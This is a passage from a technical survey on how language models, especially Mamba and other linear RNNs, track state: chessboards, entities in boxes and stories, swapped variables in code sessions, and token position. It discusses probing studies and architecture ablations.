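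None of the comparisons measures variation between training runs. Walker and Lyons computed their 95% confidence intervals by resampling the test games for one fixed trained model. The interval for the reversal in Gated DeltaNet runs from −0.25 to −0.06, which rules out luck in the choice of test games. But training with a different random seed could easily move the result by more than 0.15 points. The gains of block-diagonal SLiCE and Mamba-3 appear at all four sizes, so they are much harder to attribute to chance.

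Walker and Lyons also chose the training settings by loss on human games, where the larger models barely differ. They may therefore have passed over settings that would have been better for random play, and this could have affected some architectures more than others. The largest SLiCE used its second-best settings by that measure, because training with the best ones became unstable.

Random legal play is also only one way to test a model outside its training distribution, and not a particularly harsh one. Walker and Lyons suggest adversarial games and targeted tests of castling, en passant and promotion as next steps. When one of Balogh and Jelasity's chess transformers, trained on 10 million random games, faced an opponent that moved at random, it made an illegal move in 67% of games. Against an opponent that looked one step ahead for the move most likely to cause an error, it did so in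 97%. A model that tracks 99% of random positions correctly may similarly fail on positions that random games seldom reach.

A model that outputs the board accurately may not use it for anything else. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their transformers to output the board and the next move together, and they describe the effect on illegal moves as negligible. Board training helped a little more after 60 random opening moves. For the Lichess model, it cut the random opponent's success rate at inducing illegal moves from 50% to 34%, and the strongest opponent's from 86% to 80%. The model still broke the rules in most games against the strongest opponent, although it had learned to reproduce the board throughout training. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on a recurrent model.

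## Entities in stories and variables in code

A chessboard always has the same 64 squares, so researchers can give a model a fixed list of labels to predict. Stories and programs introduce new people, boxes and variables as they go. A model does entity tracking when it follows how the properties or contents of these entities change.

A model might read the text "The key is in the drawer. The coin is in the bag. Mia moves the key to the box." If the next words are "The coin is in the", it can finish the sentence by copying "bag", which followed the same words earlier. If the next words are "The bag contains the", no earlier phrase matches, so the model must have bound the coin to the bag. To finish "The key is in the", it must also update the key's location, since copying would give "drawer". Recalling facts learned in training, which Sharma and colleagues studied in Mamba, is a separate ability.

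### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test of updating. Each text describes seven boxes with up to three objects in each, followed by up to 12 operations that put, remove or move objects. A shortened version might be:

"Box 1 contains the cup, Box 2 contains the bell, Box 3 contains the map, Box 4 contains the hat. Move the cup from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the map from Box 3."

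The model then has to complete "Box 2 contains" with "the bell and the cup". One operation has affected Box 2, but none has affected Box 4, so a model can answer correctly for Box 4 by copying the opening description.

Each operation changes at most two boxes, so many questions are easy ones about boxes that no operation has touched. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations on the queried box. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), Llama 7B was right on 97.9% of the untouched boxes and 4.3% of the others, for an average of 28.7%. If half the questions had been about untouched boxes, its average would have been 51%.

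The same problem had distorted an earlier probing result. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas probed two transformers that read descriptions of beakers and of liquids poured between them, and the probes identified the state of about 75% of the beakers. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the data and found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial, because the beaker was either unchanged or empty at the end. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the others. Any probe for entities in Mamba's recurrent state would also need separate accuracy figures for trivial and nontrivial cases.

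In the 2023 tests, only the GPT-3.5 models beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. The strongest still named all of the box's contents correctly in over a quarter of cases after seven operations on it. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. The GPT-3.5 models had been trained on a lot of code, and Kim and colleagues later found that extra code training improved several open models' results on the task, while extra math training did not help consistently. T5, a much smaller model, became nearly perfect after training on the task itself. All of these models were transformers.

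### Moves that depend on what a box holds

The standard boxes task is easier for a fixed-size memory than it looks, because an instruction such as "Move the cup from Box 1 to Box 2" includes both the object and its new box. A model can keep one record per object and write "Box 2" into the cup's record without knowing what was there before. This update is overwriting by value, which Sarrof and colleagues proved a Mamba can do for inputs of any length. To list the contents of a box at the end, the model looks for the objects whose records contain that box.

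Kim and Schuster also tested a harder version, with operations such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2". To determine which objects move, a model must track what Box 1 holds. T5 trained on this version no longer reached near-perfect accuracy, and nearly all of its mistakes involved these operations.

The change matters for Mamba because these operations can swap the contents of two boxes. If Box 3 is empty, moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, then Box 2 to Box 1, then Box 3 to Box 2 swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. A second swap restores them, so tracking repeated swaps is the parity problem. With six full boxes and one empty one, the operations can produce any rearrangement of six sets of objects, and tracking these rearrangements is at least as hard as composing permutations of five items. Mamba with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision therefore can't solve the harder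 version at unlimited length. The actual task has only 12 operations, enough for four swaps, so the theorem doesn't imply that Mamba would fail it.

Transformers also need more depth as such chains grow. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* that a chain of n dependent changes requires at least log2(n + 1) attention layers, assuming that each layer can link only directly connected steps. They tested this on sequences of numbers where each number points to an earlier one, with chains of up to 15 steps. Standard transformers with one, two and three layers reached 49.9%, 77.6% and 90.9% accuracy, and needed four or five layers to reach 100%, close to the predicted four. A single layer that they modified to follow a whole chain at once solved the task. They did not test an SSM.

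### Answers assembled at the query

A correct answer doesn't show that a model updated its record of each box's contents as it read. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* on three transformers, mainly CodeLlama-13B but also Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last word of prompts ending in "Box 1 contains the". One set predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 objects. High accuracy would have meant that this one vector held the state of every box. A second set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set's accuracy stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%), while the second set's reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). Probes at other tokens, including the full stop after the last operation,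 did no better.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether CodeLlama applies the operations one after another in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones. They found no such order, and the model seems instead to collect the relevant objects from the whole text in parallel once the query names a box.

The model does this partly through binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) argues that a transformer gives a name and its value the same abstract label, then later finds the value by looking for the matching label. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles "Put the watch into Box 1" similarly to the opening description, passing on the object's position in the text.

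The model handles removal differently. It marks the removed object without linking the mark to a box, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This usually works in the boxes task, where no two boxes hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail on texts where it matters which box the object was removed from, and tested three cases.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
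|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The numbers are the rates at which the model wrongly left the object out. Erasing the mark inside the model restored the object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures in the first case and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the order of the operations also matters. The first two results are good evidence that the mark causes the errors.

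A transformer can work out a box's contents after the query because it can look back at the text. Mamba can't look back, but its recurrent state could hold a list of object and box pairs, with marks for removed objects, instead of the current contents of each box. The model could combine these entries when it reads the query. Repeating Tang and colleagues' first set of probes on Mamba's recurrent state would distinguish these two possibilities.

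### Short stories and smaller models

Kim and colleagues saw clear gains from code training only in models of at least 7 billion parameters. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, suspected that the boxes task requires more than tracking, because it reads like a program. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. In a typical story, Mia puts a coin and a letter in the drawer, then moves the coin to the basket and the letter to the bag.

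The test for base models compared the probabilities of two endings, such as Mia later taking the letter from the bag or from the box. People also chose between two answers and were right 79.3% of the time. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Replacing the objects with invented words or with implausible ones such as a volcano changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go where. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, at about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. All four model families tested, including OLMo 2, are transformers.

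The two studies' results on model size conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Guessing gets half the answers right in the story task, while the boxes task requires an exact list. In all of Drożdż and Heilbron's example stories, the last sentence that moves the queried object also states its new location, so a model can answer by finding the latest place bound to the object's name. It must ignore older places but doesn't have to work out a new state from an old one. Pythia's training data include code, so the study doesn't show that tracking can develop without training on code.

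This test would be easy to run on Mamba because it needs only the probabilities of two endings and works on models without instruction training. The smallest and largest of the original Mamba models have 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so both could be compared with Pythia models of similar size.

### What has been measured in recurrent models

No published work appears to report results on the boxes task for Mamba or RWKV, another linear RNN, or to probe either model for the contents of boxes. The closest results cover copying and binding more thoroughly than updating.

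Evidence from copying tasks indicates that the contents of a list persist in memory. Wang and Reid gave Mamba models lists of 80 words and read the models' activations at later commas. Words from earlier in the list stayed readable in the recurrent state, while their visibility in the residual stream changed. But Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiments showed that a model can't always retrieve a readable word. A list of words also doesn't test whether the model knows which value belongs to which name.

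Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested binding by having models read key-value pairs, then a key, and output its value. Transformers succeeded fully, and Mamba and DeltaNet came close. Causal interventions suggested that Transformers stored each association as they read the pairs, while Mamba and DeltaNet computed it only at the last state, within a single layer. A probe at an earlier token could therefore fail to find the pairing even in a Mamba model that answers correctly.

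*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) comes closest to testing entity tracking in a large language model with recurrent layers. It compares Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, the transformer that Olmo Hybrid is based on. In the entity test, a prompt gives two entities different attributes, followed by 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, and the model must then identify which entity has a given attribute. The hybrid did better on this test and at choosing "he" or "she" for a person introduced earlier, while the transformer did better at closing brackets.

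The entity test measures binding over a distance, because nothing changes between the statement and the question. It also can't show what the recurrent layers could do alone, because the hybrid still has attention. On ordinary prose, the hybrid's advantage was larger for content words such as nouns and verbs (about 3.9% more probability on average) than for function words (2.4%). The advantage nearly vanished on phrases that repeated earlier text. These results fit the idea that recurrence helps a model follow what a text is about, but nouns and verbs can be easier to predict for many other reasons.

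Only one of these results involves updates in a pure Mamba. *BABILong* (2024) places short facts about people and objects among long stretches of unrelated text. Its first task requires one fact, such as where Mary went last. The third requires three, because it asks where an object was before a given place, and the text mentions only where the person carrying it went. After fine-tuning on the tasks, a 130-million-parameter Mamba matched transformers with an added recurrent memory on the first task and did slightly better on the third. The third task requires combining facts in order, but the scores aren't split by how often the object moved, and nobody probed the model, so the results don't show whether Mamba kept a location up to date or worked it out when it reached the question.

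### Shuffled variables as a Python session

The clearest evidence on updating comes from code. In earlier tests of permutation composition, models had to give the full arrangement after every move, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. In their work on linear RNNs and code, Siems and colleagues turned the task into ordinary text by writing it as an interactive Python session, with commands followed by their printed results. The variables hold distinct values, each command rearranges some of them, and occasional print statements show part of the current state.

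Here is a session with three variables, two swaps and one print.

| Command | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c = 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| a, b = b, a | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| b, c = c, b | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| print(b) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The model's input includes the commands and the output, but not the columns for a, b and c. To predict the "3", the model has to apply both swaps in the right order, because the opposite order would leave 1 in b. If the print had come right after the first line, the model would only have needed to bind b to its value. If the session printed b again immediately, the model could copy the 3.

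A printed value also helps the model with what follows. Only two of the six possible arrangements have b = 3, so a reader who missed the swaps could infer from the printed value that a and c hold 1 and 2 in some order. Printing all three variables would remove the need to remember anything earlier, so Siems and colleagues reveal only part of the state at a time. With five variables, one printed value reduces the 120 possible arrangements to 24.

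Unlike "a = 5", the swap command contains no values, so Mamba's gate can't handle it as a simple overwrite.

### Length and the density of prints

Siems and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pre-trained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands with five variables. They varied the reveal spacing, the number of commands between prints, from 1 to 4. When each command was a swap, the model could track the variables when prints were frequent, but its accuracy dropped quickly as prints became sparser. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model did not learn the task.

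They then trained three models from scratch, each with about 280 million parameters: a transformer, DeltaNet with the usual eigenvalue range of 0 to 1, and DeltaNet with the extended range of −1 to 1. Training used the harder commands and went through four stages of 15,000 sessions each. Sessions in the first stage had 8 commands, with a print after each one. Sessions in the later stages had 16, 32 and 64 commands, with a print after every 2, 4 and 8 commands, respectively.

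Only the DeltaNet with the extended range tracked the variables reliably in tests with 128 commands and a print after every 16, which doubled both the longest sequence and the widest spacing used in training. The result is averaged over five training runs, and Siems and colleagues report that this model generalised in all of them. The transformer did not learn to track the variables. Each command spans several tokens, which probably helps DeltaNet by giving it several reflections per rearrangement.

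The comparison between the two DeltaNets is stronger than the comparison with the transformer, because the DeltaNets differ only in their eigenvalue range. Restricting that range in a single memory head of the trained model destroyed its tracking. The transformer's failure may depend more on the training set-up, since the transformers that learned to rearrange five objects in Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments trained on far more examples and got feedback after every move.

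No Mamba model was trained for this test. Mamba's transition matrices are more restricted than those of the standard DeltaNet, which failed it, so Mamba would probably fail too. Mamba-3's result is harder to predict because the model uses rotations.

Real programs often require a model to both track variables and look up values. Suppose a session sets codes = [7, 4, 9] and i, j = 0, 2, swaps i and j, and prints codes[i]. The model has to track i to the value 2 and then retrieve the item at that index, which is 9. *Olmo Hybrid* calls this state-based recall and proves, under standard assumptions, that a model combining Gated DeltaNet with attention can solve it at any length, while neither kind of layer can alone. The recurrent layers can track the index, and attention can find the item in a list too long for a fixed-size memory.

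Trained hybrids seem to divide the work between layers in a similar way. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces a circuit in which the recurrent state of a linear-attention layer holds the search target and helps build the query, and an ordinary attention layer then performs the lookup. A probe for a variable's value could fail on such a model's recurrent state, which might hold only the information needed to find the value.

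### When the text hides the change

A Python session of swaps always shows which variables change places, but ordinary code doesn't always show how the state changes. A program may branch on a random number, a model may skip the steps of a long loop, or the task may be to work out a program's input from its output. In each case, Siems and colleagues say the best a reader can do is keep a belief, which is a probability for every possible state.

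If the session above, where a, b and c hold 2, 3 and 1, continues with the line "if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a", the state is then (2, 3, 1) or (3, 2, 1), each with probability 1/2. If the program then prints a and the output is 3, the state must be (3, 2, 1).

The exact update has two steps. The first uses what a line reveals. If b(q) is the probability of state q, and S is the total probability of all states that fit the line, then

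b′(q) = b(q) / S if q fits the line, and 0 otherwise

The second step applies whatever change the line makes:

b_new(q′) = Σ_q P(q → q′) b′(q)

Here P(q → q′) is the probability that the line turns state q into q′. A linear RNN can do the second step, since the line fixes the transition matrix, and it can also set the excluded states to zero. It can't divide by S within the update, because S depends on the old belief and a linear update can't divide one part of the memory by another. The division has to happen in the readout, so the stored numbers shrink every time a line rules out a state.

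The joint representation stores one number for each possible arrangement, so it needs 6 numbers for three variables, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. In the example, the surviving state (3, 2, 1) is stored as 1/2 instead of 1. Each further coin flip followed by an informative print halves this value again, and in 32-bit numbers it reaches zero after about 150 rounds. The input term cannot restore the value, because "a is 3" fits both (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1), and the token alone isn't enough to tell which of them the earlier lines ruled out.

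The marginal representation stores a table with the probability that each variable holds each value, so it needs only 25 numbers for five variables and 100 for ten. Randomly swapping two variables averages their rows. When the program prints a and gets 3, the update sets a's entry for 3 to 1 and the other entries in that row and column to 0. The token alone determines this update, so the print fully restores that entry. The readout rescales the table until every row and column adds up to 1.

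This works as long as the program prints every variable from time to time. Suppose a, b and c start at 1, 2 and 3, and the program repeatedly flips a coin to decide whether to swap b and c, then prints b. If the printed value is 2 every time, a reader can infer each time that c holds 3. But printing b never restores the entry for "c holds 3", so the entry falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and eventually to zero.

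The marginal table also loses information about which values go together, so it can be wrong even with perfect precision. Suppose a program rotates the values 1, 2, 3 of variables a, b and c by a random number of places, which gives (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) or (3, 1, 2) with equal probability. Every entry in the table is then 1/3. If the program prints a and gets 1, the state must be (1, 2, 3), but the updated table gives b an even chance of holding 2 or 3. The joint representation would correctly give b the value 2.

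Siems and colleagues regard their constructions as strong evidence that linear RNNs have inherent difficulty with uncertain states. The constructions cover two natural ways of storing a belief, though, and the paper doesn't report training models on uncertain sessions. A deeper network might also use the nonlinear functions between its layers to rescale a belief, but each layer's memory would still have to incorporate later steps without rescaling. The problem disappears when every change is visible or when the program often prints its whole state.

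## Token position in models without positional encodings

The number of tokens read so far is a simple state that increases by one at each step, whatever the text describes. Because the update doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, the count is much easier to track than the state of a chessboard or a set of shuffled variables. Mamba receives no positional encodings, so its memory can hold the count only if the recurrence produces it.

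Transformers usually receive a position signal. An attention layer's output at each token is a weighted sum over that token and the earlier ones. Without position signals, the weights depend only on content, and the order of the terms does not change the sum. A single attention layer would therefore give the same output at the full stop for "dog bites man." and "man bites dog." To fix this, designers either add a position vector to each token's vector or use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, so that the result depends on how far apart two tokens are.

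A recurrence processes tokens one after another, so its state depends on their order. *PAM-Mamba* (2026), which describes a system for detecting actions in video, gives this as the reason Mamba needs no extra positional signal. The system still includes one, passed through a gate that starts closed and opens by an amount learned in training.

An SSM can be sensitive to token order without representing each token's position. For example, it can respond differently to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" without storing anything that marks "bites" as the second word.

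### A clock made from a fading cell

A single memory cell can keep the count in a rough form. Suppose the cell starts at 0, and every token multiplies it by 0.99 and adds 0.01. After t tokens it holds

h_t = 1 − 0.99^t

If the gate in Mamba's update is fixed at 0.01 and the input is always 1, a state cell that starts at 0 holds h = 1 − 0.99^t after t tokens. Its value is 0.096 at token 10, 0.634 at token 100 and 0.993 at token 500. A later layer can recover the position by inverting the formula, t = ln(1 − h) / ln 0.99.

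The clock loses precision as it saturates. One more token changes the reading by 0.0037 at token 100 but by only 0.00007 at token 500. If noise shifts the reading by 0.001, the estimated position is off by a quarter of a token at token 100 and by about 15 tokens at token 500.

Cells with other multipliers cover other ranges.

| Multiplier | Token 10 | Token 100 | Token 500 | Token 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
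| 0.9 | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.993 |

At token 500, the slowest of these cells still changes by 0.0006 per token, nine times as much as the middle one. Mamba's initialization already provides a wide range of such rates.

Even the best cell for each position is less precise at later positions. The reading at token t changes most in a cell with the multiplier t/(t + 1), where it changes by about 0.37/t per token. With the same noise of 0.001, the error is therefore about 0.3% of the position, which is a quarter of a token at token 100 but 14 tokens at token 5,000. A bank of fading cells should track position precisely early in a text and only roughly later. It is also poorly suited to determining whether an Othello move number is odd or even, which requires the exact count.

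Mamba-3's rotating pairs of cells could act as a different kind of clock. A turning pair repeats its angles instead of filling up, and several pairs turning at different speeds could together identify a position over a long range, as the sinusoidal encodings in some transformers do. The pairs still fade, so the clock would work only as long as their fading factors stay close to 1.

### When tokens change the clock's speed

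In a selective model, the multiplier depends on the current token. For a cell with A = −1 and a constant input of 1, the reading becomes

h_t = 1 − exp(−(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_t))

The cell therefore measures the sum of the step sizes, which is proportional to the number of tokens only if every token has the same step size. Suppose ordinary tokens multiply the cell by 0.99 and full stops multiply it by 0.9. A text of 100 tokens with ten full stops gives a reading of 0.859. Someone who assumed a constant factor of 0.99 would infer from this reading that the text had 195 tokens.

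This dependence can also be useful. If a newline resets the cell to 0, the cell measures the distance from the last newline, which may help more with code or poetry than the distance from the start of the file. Training can also make a channel's step size almost independent of the token. Mamba could then use a few of its many channels to track position and the rest for content.

*ZetaGPT* (Luo, 2026) provides some evidence on which rates a trained model uses. It describes a small language model that has no position signals and places a selective SSM layer before each attention layer. The model's cells follow the gated update above. During the first fifth of pre-training, some cells developed multipliers above 0.99 and several per cent fell below 0.5, so the model had both slow and fast cells. The multipliers also began to vary more from token to token, with their standard deviation rising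 from 0.037 to 0.094.

Luo interprets the range of rates as the model's way of representing position. The slow cells could track position, but the growing dependence on the token would make them less accurate. Luo did not try to decode position from any of them. The model's loss was still high at the end of the measured period, so a fully trained model might have different rates.

### The Jamba ablation

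The best-known evidence that Mamba layers supply position comes from an experiment that did not examine the model's internals. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of its hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. One used RoPE in its attention layers, and the other had no positional encoding.

Versions of Jamba with and without rotary position embeddings (RoPE) predicted web text, books and code equally well, with average log-probabilities that matched to three decimal places. Six of their seven benchmark scores differed by at most 1.3 points. The exception was NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, where the version without RoPE scored 50.5 and the version with it scored 46.2. Lieber and colleagues released Jamba without explicit position signals, concluding that a hybrid may not need them,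 "presumably" because the Mamba layers before the attention layers provide the information implicitly.

The result was useful for designing hybrids, and later models have made the same choice. Luo cites Kimi Linear, which interleaves a linear RNN layer with full attention and also has no explicit encodings. However, the Jamba result is weak evidence about Mamba's memory, mainly because transformers without any recurrent layers also do well without position signals. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the Jamba models. The one without encodings reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with the best method they tried. The attention layers in Jamba might therefore have managed without help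 from the Mamba layers. To separate the two explanations, Lieber and colleagues would have needed to train a pure transformer with and without RoPE in the same way.

Models with similar scores can also solve a task in different ways. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) studied three transformers with 665 million parameters that differed in where they used RoPE. Given a list of objects and boxes, a model can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the object's name. The study used activation patching on pairs of prompts where the two methods would lead to different answers. With RoPE in every layer, 17.6% of the answers followed the place in the list. The share was 19.4% when half the layers attended only to nearby tokens but all kept RoPE, and 10.0% when the remaining global layers had no RoPE. The model with less RoPE was better at answering questions and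 at finding several targets in a long text, but worse at distinguishing similar keys. Jamba's better score on NarrativeQA without RoPE is consistent with this result, although one gap between two training runs could easily be chance.

### How researchers probe for position

Haviv and colleagues also tested directly whether their transformers represented position. They trained a small neural network with one hidden layer on the token vectors after each layer to predict each token's index, from 0 to 1,023. They measured the mean distance between the predicted and true index, which would be about 256 if the network always guessed the middle.

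In the model without positional encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but within four layers it could predict a token's position. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as on the model with learned position vectors. It was most accurate near the start of the text and became less precise further on.

Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen position, which raised the loss there from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the model uses position information, but shuffling turns the text into nonsense, so any model that relies on word order would have a higher loss, whether or not it represents the index.

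Haviv and colleagues suggest that the information comes from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can infer a token's position from the number of tokens visible to it. If so, transformers that attend in both directions should fail without positional encodings. One such model, trained to fill in missing words, had a perplexity of 147 without encodings and about 4 with them. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a causal transformer can recover exact positions using a special first token. If only that token is marked with a 1 and attention averages evenly over t tokens, the average is 1/t, which the next part of the layer can convert to t.

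*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes another source of position information. Neighbouring tokens attend to almost the same earlier tokens, so their output vectors tend to be similar, and the similarity falls with distance. Zuo and colleagues measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the vector more similar to a given token's. The score was around 0.5, the chance level, before the first attention layer, and usually at least 0.97 after it in untrained networks. Training lowered the score, especially in the upper layers.

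The probe was trained on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested on sequences of 0 to 4, so it could not succeed by memorising which digits tend to appear where. Given only the vectors of an untrained network, it did badly. It did well when given the similarity between each vector and the last one in the sequence, which is a relative measure.

The same similarity should appear in an untrained Mamba model. If a cell with a multiplier of 0.99 adds up unrelated inputs, then after enough text its values at two tokens d apart have a correlation of about 0.99^d. The correlation is about 0.99 for neighbouring tokens and 0.61 for tokens 50 apart. It reflects how far apart two memory states are, but not where either one is in the text.

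### The missing probe on Mamba

Nobody appears to have published results from applying Haviv and colleagues' probe to Mamba or any other linear RNN. The two closest studies do not try to decode how many tokens the model has read.

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do et al., 2025) trained linear probes on pre-trained transformers, hybrids and SSMs, including Mamba, Mamba-2, Mamba-3, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet. The models read either a list of 35 key-value pairs or 13 documents, followed by a question. The probes had to predict where in the input the answer was from the vector at the last token. On average, this location was easier to decode from transformers than from SSMs. The task tests whether a model can recall an item's position when the question arrives. A model might represent its current position perfectly and still fail because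 it had not stored a position with each item. The probes also used the output of each layer, so they would miss a position that stayed in the recurrent state.

In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 150 million parameters directly on a similar task. Each model read 200 tokens, then one of those tokens again, and had to output a special token for its position. A transformer with RoPE reached 95% accuracy after about 7 million examples. A transformer without positional encodings and the hybrids needed about 12 million. Mamba and Mamba-2 did not reach 95% within 20 million examples, even with larger recurrent states.

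A tenth of the way through training, however, the pure SSMs could already give the positions of tokens near the start and end of the sequence, while the transformer still could not. The SSMs learned the positions in between gradually. A bank of fading cells would explain the accuracy near the start, because its values change fastest early in the sequence. Recency could explain the accuracy near the end, because the last tokens have faded least and, in a sequence of known length, counting back from the end also gives the position.

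The architectures also learned different embeddings for the 200 position tokens. Mamba-2's embeddings formed a smooth spiral when projected to two dimensions, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Hybrids also placed neighbours close together, but transformers did not, with or without RoPE. Nothing in the training data rewarded a near miss, so the order must come from the way the network computes its answer. A bank of clocks would naturally produce this order, because its readings at tokens 100 and 101 are nearly the same and the model would often confuse the two.

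This is the best evidence so far that Mamba represents position in a graded form, but it is indirect. The embeddings are fixed weights, not the memory of a model processing a text. The models were also trained on a task that requires positions, whereas language modeling may depend little on them.

A direct test would train Haviv and colleagues' probe separately on the recurrent state and the residual stream of a pre-trained Mamba. The test would also need an untrained baseline, because any slowly decaying state cell whose input has a nonzero average roughly tracks position even without training. Comparing texts with the same number of tokens but different amounts of punctuation would also help. If the predicted index shifts with the punctuation, the probe is decoding accumulated step sizes rather than a token count.

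### Adding position signals to Mamba

Adding explicit positional encodings helps recurrent models a lot on several small tasks, which suggests that recurrence alone does not supply everything they need to know about position. *Positional Encoding Helps Recurrent Neural Networks Handle a Large Vocabulary* (2024) studied networks that read a list such as 8, 29, 2, 11 and had to output it in reverse. Sinusoidal encodings helped recurrent networks when the list could contain many different items. The study also included S4D, an SSM with a diagonal transition matrix that does not depend on the token.

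*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) tests Mamba on arithmetic with sequences of eight numbers. Two neighbouring tokens, each from 1 to 4, specify the amount to add to the number before them. Token 3 means "subtract 2" and token 4 means "subtract 8", so "3, 4" should subtract 10, but in the training data it always subtracts 6. The training data omits "4, 3". A model that combines the two operations would subtract 10 for this pair, while one that treats it as equivalent to "3, 4" would subtract 6.

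Mamba usually subtracted 10. Chen and colleagues traced this to the short convolution before the SSM update, which has a separate weight for each of the last four tokens and so gives "3, 4" and "4, 3" quite different representations. The answers barely changed when they blocked the flow of the relevant tokens through the recurrent state, but Mamba switched to the mirror-image answer when they set all the convolution weights to 1. Because the convolution can encode order by itself over short distances, success on such a task doesn't show whether the recurrent state holds a position.

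They also added positional encodings to a two-layer Mamba that had learned neither answer when trained from one particular set of random starting weights. With the encodings, it learned the mirror-image answer. The encodings therefore gave the network something it had not obtained from its own memory in training, although an extra input can also change training in ways unrelated to position.

Another of their tasks puts the tokens farther apart, beyond the reach of the convolutions. The model reads five different orderings of the same three numbers, some unrelated tokens, and then one of the five orderings in reverse, and it has to say which of the five it was. Mamba reached 100% accuracy on its training data but did no better than random guessing on new sequences, while a transformer solved the task.

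Chen and colleagues fixed Mamba's failure by letting the tokens bypass the convolution and adding a position embedding. The modified model did better than the transformer. They attributed the failure to the convolution, but also reported that the position embedding played a significant part in the fix. If so, the recurrent state alone did not give the model a usable record of where each number had been. The models had only a few layers and a width of at most 128, so larger ones may not need these changes.

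### Inputs longer than those in training

A model that has learned to handle position in general should cope with longer inputs than it saw in training. Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) tested this with images of handwritten characters in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*. They removed the convolution from their models. The models read small patches from random places in an image, each with its coordinates, and had to fill in the patches at other coordinates. The order of the patches carried no information.

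Extra patches improved Mamba's reconstructions up to about twice the maximum number used in training. At about four times that maximum, the reconstructions were worse than predicting the average patch. Adding layers improved the images, but neither more layers nor a larger recurrent state changed the number of patches at which Mamba failed. A comparable transformer did not fail on longer inputs. Its inputs carried coordinates instead of sequence positions, so longer inputs contained no position signal that was absent from training.

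Text tasks can give the opposite result. Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained models to find and continue a pair of tokens in strings of up to 100 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba-2 did better on the longer strings than a transformer with RoPE, and about as well as a transformer without positional encodings.

The image task shows why a memory might need position information even when order is irrelevant. To give every patch equal weight, a running average must use a gate of 1/t, which is 0.1 at token 10 and 0.001 at token 1,000. A cell with a fixed gate g remembers roughly the last 1/g tokens, so its gate can suit only one range of lengths. Rathjens and colleagues found such a compromise in their models, which did slightly better on short inputs when trained on up to 1,024 patches rather than 4,096, but forgot sooner. After 16,384 patches of one image and 8,192 of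 another, reconstructions from the models trained on up to 1,024 patches showed only the second image, while those from the models trained on up to 4,096 still contained traces of the first.

Putting the total sequence length in a token at the start improved Mamba's reconstructions within the training range but made the model generalise less well beyond that range. The improvement is consistent with Mamba tracking its position, because knowing how many tokens it has read would not reveal how many remain.

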